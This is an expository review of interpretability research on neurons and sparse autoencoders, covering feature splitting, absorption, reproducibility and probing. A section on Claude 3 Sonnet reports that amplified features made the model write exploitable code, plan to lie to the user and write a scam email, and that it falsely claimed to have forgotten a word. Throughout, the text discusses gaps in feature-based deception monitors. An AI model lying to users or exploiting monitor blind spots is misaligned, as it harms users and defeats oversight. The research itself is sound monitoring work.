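A neuron that recurs in separate training runs is less likely to be an accident of training. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, searched for such neurons in five versions of GPT2-medium that differed only in their starting point. They recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens and found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other versions. Some correlation is likely by chance with so many candidates, so they repeated the search after randomly mixing each layer's neurons. A neuron's excess correlation is

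excess = average over the other versions of (best match among neurons − best match among random mixtures)

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons, or about 1.3%, had an excess correlation above 0.5. The researchers called these neurons universal, but noted that the cut-off was arbitrary. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT2-small.

Universal neurons were usually inactive but occasionally very active, as one would expect of neurons that respond to one rare thing. Most had a clear interpretation. Many responded to a single word or part of a word, and 18 of the 26 letters each had a neuron that responded most to that letter. Others responded to the token after a comma, to medical text or to places in Japan.

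Some neurons had a clear role with little connection to any concept in the input. Certain neurons near the output lowered the probability that the next token would be a year. Another made the model less confident about the next token without much changing which tokens it preferred. A search for neurons that match concepts in the text could easily miss these.

Gurnee and colleagues took the small share of universal neurons as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for understanding most of a network's behaviour. However, the few that recur may be disproportionately important. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that setting them to zero changed the models' predictions much more than setting all the other neurons to zero.

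### The conclusion by 2024 and its weak point

By 2024, most researchers had given up on neurons as the basic unit of language models. Arora and colleagues write that a general belief that neurons were not an interpretable basis led to alternatives such as sparse autoencoders. The evidence was substantial, but much of it came from judging a neuron by its whole range of activations. Huang and colleagues counted a neuron as active whenever its value was above zero, however slightly. The search for universal neurons used correlations over all tokens, most of which activate a given neuron weakly or not at all.

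Using correlation to identify universal neurons can miss good detectors. Suppose two neurons in different models both jump to 10 on the same 0.1% of tokens, and otherwise vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The rare jumps add only about 0.1 to each neuron's variance, while the other variation contributes 1. The correlation is about 0.1/1.1, or 0.09, far too low for either neuron to count as universal. Yet with a threshold of 5, both neurons would detect those tokens almost perfectly.

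Whether weak activations matter depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to explain a model's computation can't ignore them, because later layers receive them too, and the SoLU experiments suggest that they can carry features of their own. A monitor only needs a threshold above which the neuron is reliable. Among these studies, only sparse probing fitted such a threshold to each neuron, and it found single neurons that detected French text and Go code well. Later work on neurons also used thresholds and treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate features.

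Editing one neuron did not change GPT-2 XL's answers, and this result does not depend on a threshold. But it shows only that one neuron was not enough. A concept can depend on a group of individually meaningful neurons, as the concept of a ski resort did in the image classifier.

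## Sparse autoencoders, 2023 to 2024: learning directions from data

Researchers who found neurons hard to interpret could train models with more interpretable neurons, as Anthropic had tried with SoLU, or look for more interpretable directions inside ordinary models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) explain why Anthropic gave up on the first approach. Suppose text comes in four equally common contexts, each followed by its own token, and a model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on in only one context, the model predicts that token perfectly and guesses among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on in two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though the model has no superposition.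 The researchers also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and found that individual neurons could still be polysemantic.

Researchers used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to learn a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations, without labeling any data or choosing the concepts in advance.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network with one wide hidden layer. It takes an activation vector h from one place in the language model, and its first half, the encoder, computes a value for each of n features:

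fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·h + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of weights and bᵢ is a bias. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activation vector from these values:

ĥ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The vectors d₁ to dₙ are the directions in the dictionary, and c is a fixed offset. There are usually many more directions than the activation vector has dimensions. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise

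|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

averaged over millions or billions of activation vectors. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, called an L1 penalty, which pushes most of the values to zero. The constant λ sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy. The directions have length 1, because otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by making the values tiny and the directions long.

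Suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary has three directions, (0.8, 0.6) for "dog", (−0.8, 0.6) for "car" and (0, −1) for "tree". The encoder weights are the same as the directions, and the biases and the offset are zero. A dog at strength 5 produces the activation (4, 3). The encoder's weighted sums are 5 for dog, −1.4 for car and −3 for tree, and the ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, giving (5, 0, 0). The decoder returns 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4, 3), which is the original activation.

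A dictionary that contained the two neurons' own axes could also rebuild (4, 3), using the values 4 and 3, but its penalty would be 7λ, compared with 5λ for the single dog direction. If dogs are common in the data, the penalty therefore favours a direction that points towards the activations dogs produce.

The encoder is less reliable when several features are active. A dog and a car together produce (0, 6), and the encoder gives each a value of 3.6 instead of 5. If we change the encoder weights to (5/8, 5/6) for dog and (−5/8, 5/6) for car, the values are correct whether one or both are present. This is an advantage of learning the encoder weights separately from the directions. But with the new weights, a dog next to a tree gets a value of only 0.8, down from 2 with the old weights. Slower methods can search for the best combination of directions for each input. Bricken and colleagues avoided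 them partly because they might find features that the language model can't extract, since its layers also rely on weighted sums followed by a nonlinearity.

In a real model, one token activates many features at once. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) lists the five strongest features on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". One responds to that bridge, one to the word "bridge" in several languages, one to phrases containing "Golden Gate", one to the word "Bridge" in the names of specific bridges, and one to names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

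### TopK, JumpReLU and transcoders

The L1 penalty also makes the values too small. In the dog example, the loss for a value f is (5 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the best value is 4.8 instead of 5. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoided this shrinkage with a method called TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest values for each token. Every token then has exactly k active features, however simple or complicated it is. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU to SAEs, which lets the number vary. JumpReLU leaves values above a learned threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero, and training penalises the number of active features rather than their size.

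An SAE describes the activations at one point in a model, but not how a layer turns its input into its output. A transcoder has the same kind of encoder and decoder, but it takes an MLP layer's input and learns to predict the layer's output. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) compared transcoders with SAEs trained on MLP outputs. A language model read a description of each feature and judged which text excerpts activated it. With 32 active features per token in one small model, this judge scored 70.2% on SAE features and 78.7% on transcoder features. It scored 80.9% on a transcoder variant that adds a direct linear path from input to output, so the sparse features don't have to reproduce the linear part of the layer's computation. Later researchers found that many transcoder features closely match single neurons.

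### Learned directions compared with neurons

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of two small Pythia models. They scored the features with the automated method OpenAI had used on the neurons of GPT-2 XL, and compared them with the stream's own coordinates, random directions, and directions from two standard statistical techniques. The SAE features scored far higher in the early layers. In layer 4, one of the statistical techniques, independent component analysis, did about as well, and in the last layer the SAE had almost no advantage.

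The residual stream's coordinates scored no better than random directions, but they are not neurons, so this comparison did not test neurons. Cunningham and colleagues also tried MLP layers, with mixed success. Many features were easier to interpret than the neurons, but many others were dead (never active). In one dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, possibly fewer than half were active enough to score. Residual-stream dictionaries with fewer features than dimensions scored about as well as larger ones. High scores therefore show that an SAE has found better directions, but not that the layer holds more features than dimensions.

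Bricken and colleagues compared features with neurons more directly. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, then trained an SAE with 4,096 features on those neurons' activations. One of the researchers scored the interpretability of 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He judged examples from the whole range of activations, because the earlier work on SoLU had relied too much on the strongest ones. The researchers considered a score above 8 quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, meaning he couldn't even guess what a typical neuron represented. In another test, Claude, Anthropic's language model, used a description of each feature or neuron to judge which next tokens it made more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

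One feature responded to text in Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were in this script, but they made up 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share rose from 25% when the feature was barely active to 98% when it was strongly active. No single neuron was equivalent to the feature. The neuron whose activations correlated most with it responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and 27 neurons had a weight of at least 0.1 in the feature's direction. In the researchers' examples, the feature did not respond to a common Arabic prefix meaning "the", where a second Arabic feature was active. A monitor for Arabic text would therefore need both features.

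The features were also more reproducible than the neurons. The researchers trained a second transformer from a different random start and trained an SAE on it. For each feature in the first model, they found the feature in the second whose activations correlated with it most. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched neurons. Some of this difference may come from each feature having 4,096 candidate matches, while each neuron had 512. This is compatible with McCann's finding that dictionaries don't transfer between models, because features can respond to the same text in two models and still point in different directions.

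These models were tiny, and nobody knew whether SAEs would work on large ones. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published results for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in public use. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream at the model's middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token.

The researchers tested whether features in the residual stream were just copies of neurons from earlier layers. They correlated a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary with every neuron in all the preceding layers. For 82% of the sampled features, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. The researchers looked at the text that activated some of these neurons and saw almost no resemblance to the features. However, as in the search for universal neurons, correlation can miss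 a neuron that matches a feature only when the neuron is strongly active. The low correlations are therefore good evidence that the features are not copies of neurons over the neurons' whole range of activation, but weaker evidence that no neuron could detect the same concepts with a suitable threshold.

They then compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, described each one from examples and used the description to predict its activations on new text. On average, the predictions were significantly better for features. In a second test, Opus rated how well the activating text fitted the description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match), and the features again did better than neurons from the layer before.

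Both tests covered the neurons' full range of activity. An SAE sets most of its features to exactly zero on any given token, which may give them an advantage over neurons that are weakly active almost everywhere. But Paulo and colleagues report that, in earlier work, SAE features scored much better than neurons even when researchers counted only the most active neurons in a layer, so weak activity probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The comparison also treats units one at a time, so it doesn't show that the features together miss some of what the layer does, while the neurons together account for all of it.

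### How much of the model the features capture

We can measure what an SAE leaves out by replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them and checking how well the model still predicts text. When Cunningham and colleagues did this in one layer of their smallest model, its perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing among) rose from 25 to 40.

Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP layer's output with their autoencoder's reconstruction and compared the damage to the model's predictions with the damage from removing that output entirely. The reconstruction preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to the predictions. A larger dictionary, with 131,072 features, preserved 94.5%.

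Such percentages can make an SAE look better than it is. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on the residual stream of GPT-4, using activations from 40 billion tokens. It scored 98.2% on the same kind of measure. But that score is relative to setting the residual stream to zero, which does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. The researchers therefore also compared GPT-4 with models trained using less computation, and found that with the reconstruction in place, it predicted text as well as a model trained with 10% as much. They wrote that many of the features they found, especially in GPT-4, were not yet monosemantic enough.

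On Claude 3 Sonnet, the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. A monitor that uses only the features therefore misses up to 35% of the variance. Variance is also a poor measure of importance, because a small part of the activation vector can have a large effect on the output.

The most active features were not always the most important for the answer either. Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and set each active feature to zero in turn. The five features whose removal most reduced the probability of the correct answer, Sacramento, included one for California and one for the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team. But the California feature ranked only 97th by activity, and the Lakers feature 70th. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects.

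### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues found that a larger dictionary, besides adding new features, often has several narrower features in place of one from a smaller dictionary. They called this feature splitting. Their example was base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. With 512 features, one feature responded to base64 strings. With 4,096 features, there were three. One responded mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third to strings that encoded ordinary text. With 16,384 features, there were many more.

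The third feature surprised the researchers, who had not thought to look for that distinction. They conjectured that the model has an ideal set of narrow features, and that a smaller dictionary summarises groups of them. Splitting alone doesn't establish this, because it would also occur if a larger dictionary gave common combinations their own directions, as in Smith's example of a "red triangle" direction in a network that represents colour and shape separately.

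Features also split in Claude 3 Sonnet. One "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The larger dictionaries also contained features for concepts missing from the smallest, such as a group of earthquake features. Because of splitting, a broad concept such as deception may have no single feature in a large dictionary. Someone monitoring for it would then have to find all the narrow features and combine them.

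### Which concepts get a feature

Templeton and colleagues tested how complete their dictionaries were by searching them for concepts that Sonnet had clearly learned. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features in the largest dictionary for only about 60% of the boroughs.

They then searched for features for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. Whether a concept had a feature depended mainly on how often its name occurred in text similar to the SAE's training data. A dictionary was more likely than not to include a concept once the concept's frequency reached about one divided by the number of live features. They counted a feature as dead if it never activated on 10 million tokens.

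| Size of dictionary | Dead features | Live features | Concept frequency for about even odds of a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | once per 1.0 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | once per 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | once per 12 million tokens |

The observed frequencies were slightly lower than those in the last column. By this rule, a concept that occurs once per billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion live features, more than 80 times as many as the largest one had. If 65% of the features were still dead, the dictionary would need almost 3 billion in total. The training data would probably have to grow in proportion, since a concept has to appear in it a certain number of times for an SAE to learn it.

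Better training can reduce the number of dead features. In the SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4, only 7% of features were dead, compared with up to 90% without countermeasures. They set each feature's initial encoder weights to match its direction, and also trained dead features to predict what the live ones missed. These methods waste less of the dictionary, but rare concepts still need just as many live features.

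A combination of features can still identify a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A monitor could use such combinations, but someone would have to know which ones to look for. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature. They expected that finding all of them in every layer with existing methods would take much more computing power than training the model had.

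### Safety-relevant features in Claude 3 Sonnet

The researchers could not read through all 34 million features, so they searched for those related to possible harms. They gave the model text about a topic and looked for features that were active on it but not on similar text about something else. Language models then wrote short descriptions of what each feature responded to.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" reported features for security vulnerabilities in code, hidden backdoors, flattery, scam emails, biological weapons, the desire to seize power, and people deceiving others. One feature responded to people biding their time and hiding their strength, and another to people betraying others after gaining an advantage. Many features responded to both examples and discussions of a concept, and some also responded to pictures, although the SAEs were trained only on text. For instance, the backdoor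 feature was active on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive.

To test whether the features affected behaviour, the researchers split the activation vector into the SAE's reconstruction and the error. They set one feature to a chosen value, left the error unchanged, and ran the rest of the model. With the vulnerability feature at five times its highest observed value, Sonnet wrote code with a memory bug that attackers can often exploit. With a secrecy feature at the same multiple, it planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user. With the scam feature at ten times its highest observed value, it wrote an email asking for a million dollars, which it normally refused to do.

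These values are far outside the normal range. The experiments show that the directions can cause the behaviour, but not that they do so in normal use. The researchers suspected that they needed such extreme values because they were changing one feature at a time, whereas several related features would usually be active together.

Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into the existence of such features. A model trained on many stories about betrayal should be expected to represent betrayal, and representing lies is different from being able to lie or actually lying. They wrote that their work did not show that any of the features were useful for safety, and that the more interesting question was when the features become active. Asking Sonnet about itself activated features for threatening AI and for being trapped, among others. This could have a harmless explanation. For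 example, the feature for dangerous AI might become active when the model explains that it was trained to be harmless.

They also found it hard to measure sensitivity, which is how reliably a feature responds when its concept is present. In a basic check, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge responded strongly to the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages. A monitor for deception needs the same kind of evidence, but we have no comparable set of texts in which we know the model is deceiving someone.

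"Scaling Monosemanticity" came closest in one small experiment. The researchers asked Sonnet to forget a word, and it replied that it had, which is impossible because the word was still in its input. Just before the reply, a feature for inner conflict was active, which the researchers might not have predicted. Setting this feature to twice its maximum made the model reveal the word and explain that it couldn't forget. Setting a feature for openness and honesty to a high value also produced a truthful answer.

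A researcher who already knows which behaviour to look for could fit a direction to examples instead of training an SAE. Templeton and colleagues compared how well the two methods steered the model, using seven features that they had found with only one or two examples each. They fitted each direction by taking the difference between the model's average activations on positive and negative examples. The fitted direction worked about as well as the feature in two cases and failed in the other five, including secrecy and flattery. The comparison favoured the SAE features, because they had picked features that already worked for steering and had given the other method very little data. They noted that with more examples it might do as well or better.

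## Are the learned directions the model's own units? Tests from 2024 to 2026

Templeton and colleagues had shown that SAE features can match recognisable concepts and change a model's behaviour. Features that do both might still not be the units the model computes with, because there may be many ways to divide a layer's activations into interpretable directions. A monitor that reads a few well-tested features could work in either case, but a search for every unit related to deception works only if the SAE's features include the units the model uses.

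In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They doubt that SAEs find such a set.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues compared SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 features, all trained on the same layer of the smallest GPT-2. Their method, SAE stitching, inserts a feature from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. The error falls if the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and rises if the feature overlaps with what is already there, because the same information is then counted twice. A feature tended to reduce the error if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE.

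By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary were new compared with the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". On text where this feature was active, the smallest dictionary's error rose by 0.59, twice the rise in the larger one's. Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, as the missing London boroughs in Claude 3 Sonnet had suggested.

Other features in the larger dictionaries were close to several smaller-dictionary features at once, which suggested that they were combinations. Smith had predicted this with his example of coloured shapes, and the L1 penalty explains it. Suppose "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions and a blue square contains each at strength 1. Two separate features then incur a penalty of 2λ. A single "blue square" feature that points halfway between them gives an equally good reconstruction with a value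 of √2, so its penalty is only 1.41λ. A large enough dictionary will therefore tend to add the combination.

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" rewrote each of 49,152 feature directions as a sum of an average of four directions from a list of 2,304. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A feature for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

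This is good evidence that large dictionaries contain many features that a smaller dictionary would describe as combinations, but weaker evidence that the model builds "Einstein" from those parts. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the rest may include whatever is specific to Einstein. A model could also have a separate direction for Einstein that lies close to the directions of related concepts, as happens in small networks when features are correlated. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist and advise researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits the task.

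### Absorption

The same pressure can leave gaps in a feature that otherwise looks reliable, a problem Chanin and colleagues called "feature absorption". *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes an example from their work, in which a dictionary has a general feature for words that start with L and a specific feature for the token "lion". Both should activate on "lion", but the specific feature may stop the general one from activating.

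Suppose the model represents "starts with L" as (1, 0) and everything else about the word "lion" as (0, 1), so "lion" produces (1, 1). Using two separate features again incurs a penalty of 2λ. Because every "lion" starts with L, the SAE can reconstruct "lion" equally well by pointing the lion feature along (1, 1) and keeping the L feature inactive on that word, which reduces the penalty to 1.41λ. Encoder weights of (1, −1) for the L feature give 0 for "lion" and 1 for an ordinary L word such as "lamp", at (1, 0).

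A test of the L feature on a random sample of words would probably find no errors, because "lion" is rare. A general "deception" feature could likewise stay inactive on one kind of deception that has its own feature. The Arabic feature that Bricken and colleagues studied may be a real case, since it did not respond to a common prefix that had a second Arabic feature. Paulo and Belrose found no absorption in their SAEs, which they trained on MLP layers, but the available test may have missed some cases because researchers had mostly used it on the residual stream.

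### Dictionaries from different random starts

If SAEs find a model's own units, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. The researchers paired the features of the two SAEs to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

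Dictionaries trained in separate runs on the small model shared only 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,072 features, they shared 30%. Across nine runs on the small model, about 35% of a run's features had no match in any of the other eight. Agreement rose with longer training but fell as the dictionaries grew, so larger dictionaries did not seem to be converging on one true list of features.

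Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description predicted where the feature would be active with a score of 0.87 out of 1. The most similar feature in the other run had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 with it. A researcher who uses only one dictionary may therefore miss an interpretable feature that another run would have found.

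Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a more favourable account. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on the residual stream of GPT-2. For each feature, they counted how many other runs contained a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. The unstable features were active less often and were more likely to respond to word fragments. Removing them damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features.

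Individual unstable features did not recur across runs, but the unstable features in each run covered largely the same part of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial activations, giving 80 features ordinary directions in a 32-dimensional space and confining 20 more to a single plane. Their SAEs found the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a feature learned for the plane had only about a 25% chance of recurring. Many sets of directions can describe a crowded plane about equally well, so the random start determines which set the SAE learns. The researchers do not claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

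The share of unstable features also depends on the type of SAE. With about the same number of active features, 0.3% of features were unstable in an SAE with the L1 penalty, compared with 9.8% in a TopK SAE. However, the L1 SAE explained less of the variance (83%, compared with 89%).

### Why the most important features can be the least reproducible

The results of Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the features that matter most are the ones that recur across runs. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked TopK features by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero, and found the opposite at the very top of the ranking. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. Four other models showed a similar pattern.

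They traced this to a single direction, which accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models they tested. It accounted for so much because, on certain tokens, a few coordinates of the residual stream take huge values, like the oversized coordinates described earlier.

Suppose this direction is (1, 0) and the activation is (8, 0). A feature that points along (1, 0) can reconstruct it with a value of 8. Two features with the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) can do the same with a value of 5 each, because their second coordinates cancel. TopK limits how many features are active but not how large their values are, so it doesn't favor the single feature, and different runs learn different sets. If we then remove the first of the two features, the reconstruction becomes (4, −3). The removal introduces the −3 as an error, which makes the removed feature look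 important. In four models, errors like this one, which lie outside the dominant direction, accounted for 88% to 100% of the damage from removing a top feature.

An L1 penalty would be 8λ for the single feature and 10λ for the pair. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 6% to 95%, and reconstruction stayed about as good. They also tried removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards, and 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features then recurred in the affected models. Only 44% to 68% of the whole dictionary did, so this correction makes the most important features reproducible but not all of them.

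Gerasimov and colleagues also studied GPT-2 but didn't report this problem, possibly because they rescaled the activations before training. Delisle and Tan found that some kinds of rescaling largely remove the problem.

The dominant direction also inflates the variance-explained score. An SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. A concept that lies mostly outside that direction could be almost absent from the reconstruction without noticeably lowering the score.

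### Recovering features that researchers planted

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare an SAE's dictionary with. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore made artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation a weighted sum of about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time to match the data.

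When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. One of them, BatchTopK, limits the average number of active features rather than the number for each activation. It matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.

In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about 1 of every 16 activations and the rarest in about 1 of every 300,000. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

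These percentages are less striking when weighted by how often features are active. With this spread of frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. An SAE that recovers only these common features can therefore describe much of what happens in the layer. But a monitor may need the rare features, and Templeton and colleagues had also found that rare concepts were the least likely to have a feature.

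The artificial data were also very crowded. Two random directions in 100 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.1, so 20 active features together disturb the reading along any other direction by about √20 × 0.1, or 0.45, compared with a typical strength of 1 for an active feature. With almost 3,200 inactive features, dozens would read above 1 by chance, even along the correct directions. Real models have thousands of dimensions. But TopK succeeded on equally crowded data when the features were equally common, so crowding alone doesn't make recovery impossible. The experiment is strong evidence that a high share of explained variance doesn't guarantee the right features, but it doesn't measure what share of a real model's features an SAE recovers.

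### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues then tested how well a dictionary would score if some of its parts were never learned. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. In one version, they fixed the directions at random values and trained only the encoder. In another, they fixed the encoder weights, which largely determine when each feature is active. In a third, called "soft-frozen", the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

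They scored interpretability by how well a language model's description of a feature predicted which excerpts activated it. The soft-frozen dictionaries scored nearly as well as fully trained ones, 0.87 against 0.90. For BatchTopK SAEs, the other scores were:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Detecting a concept with one feature | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
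| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Guessing would score 0.5 on detection. The editing test checks, for example, whether changing features can make the model say that Paris is in Japan while still saying that people in Paris speak French.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these measures can't certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. Their case is strongest for detection. With tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance, so even a dictionary of random directions comes close to a trained one. But no constrained version came close on every measure. Random directions did best of the three on detection and worst on editing. In a larger set of 30 comparisons, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30, and did significantly better on detection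 in 21 and on editing in 20.

The soft-frozen directions are also less random than their name suggests, because they can learn to point substantially towards real features. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. A random direction in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of only 0.02 with a given feature. The encoder can also learn when each feature should be active, which is what the interpretability score measures. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

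The experiment therefore weakens the evidence that SAE features are the model's units, but it doesn't show that they aren't. Korznikov and colleagues describe it as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on the method.

Reproducibility may be a better test. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Many of the features still received high interpretability scores, but very few recurred across runs, unlike the features from the trained GPT-2. A feature that recurs is therefore more likely to reflect something in the model, although it could still be a combination of smaller units.

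### Detecting a named concept

If SAE features were close to the model's own concepts, they might make good inputs to a detector, especially when there is little data to train it. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a tweet is happy or whether a headline appeared on a front page. They used activations from Gemma-2-9B and SAEs that Google DeepMind released for it.

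For each task, they found the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between positive and negative examples, and fitted a linear probe to those features. They compared these SAE probes with five standard methods applied directly to the activations, including a linear probe. They measured how often each method scored a positive example above a negative one, where guessing would give 0.5.

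With so many methods, one will often win by luck. To account for this, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method that did best on a validation set and then tested it on new data, with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes made the average result slightly worse. SAE probes also didn't help on average when there were as few as two training examples or when one class was rare. In a direct comparison on data with wrong labels, they did no better than an ordinary linear probe.

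They often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One feature identified the phrase "living room" in English text with a score of 0.99, but when the researchers translated the text into French, the feature was inactive on the phrase and its score fell to 0.64. But the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet had responded in several languages, so a feature's description alone doesn't show how broadly the feature applies.

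An earlier experiment at Anthropic found a small advantage for SAE probes, but Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that this may be because they were compared with weak alternatives. When Kantamneni and colleagues took each feature's highest value over all the tokens in a text, SAE probes beat ordinary probes that read only the last token on 19.6% of tasks. When the ordinary methods could also use a probe that learned which tokens to weight most, the figure fell to 8.7%.

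*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, gave similar results on 500 concepts, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) recount in *Position*. Four methods, including a linear probe and asking a language model, detected the concepts better than SAE features did. Prompting and further training both steered the model better than raising a feature's value did. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also published negative results in 2025 and said it would give SAE research lower priority.

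These results help in choosing a detector, but they are only indirect evidence about a model's units. An SAE's features contain no more information than the activations from which it computes them, and usually less, so a probe on the activations has an advantage. Kantamneni and colleagues note that even a dictionary of the true features might improve probes only slightly. Prompting doesn't require access to the model's internal activations, so its success isn't evidence of whether the features are real.

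### Finding a concept nobody named

Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results all come from tasks in which someone names a concept in advance and then tries to detect it or steer towards it. They think SAEs are more useful for finding concepts the researcher hasn't named, such as what makes people click on some headlines more than others, or what a model represents halfway through a poem. A linear probe can't answer such questions, because the researcher has to choose its concept first.

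Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on numerical representations of headlines, selected the features that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. The descriptions gave more statistically significant hypotheses than several other methods did, and human raters found them more helpful. Lindsey and colleagues used a related method to study how a model wrote a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". By changing the model's activations, they confirmed that it had planned the rhyme.

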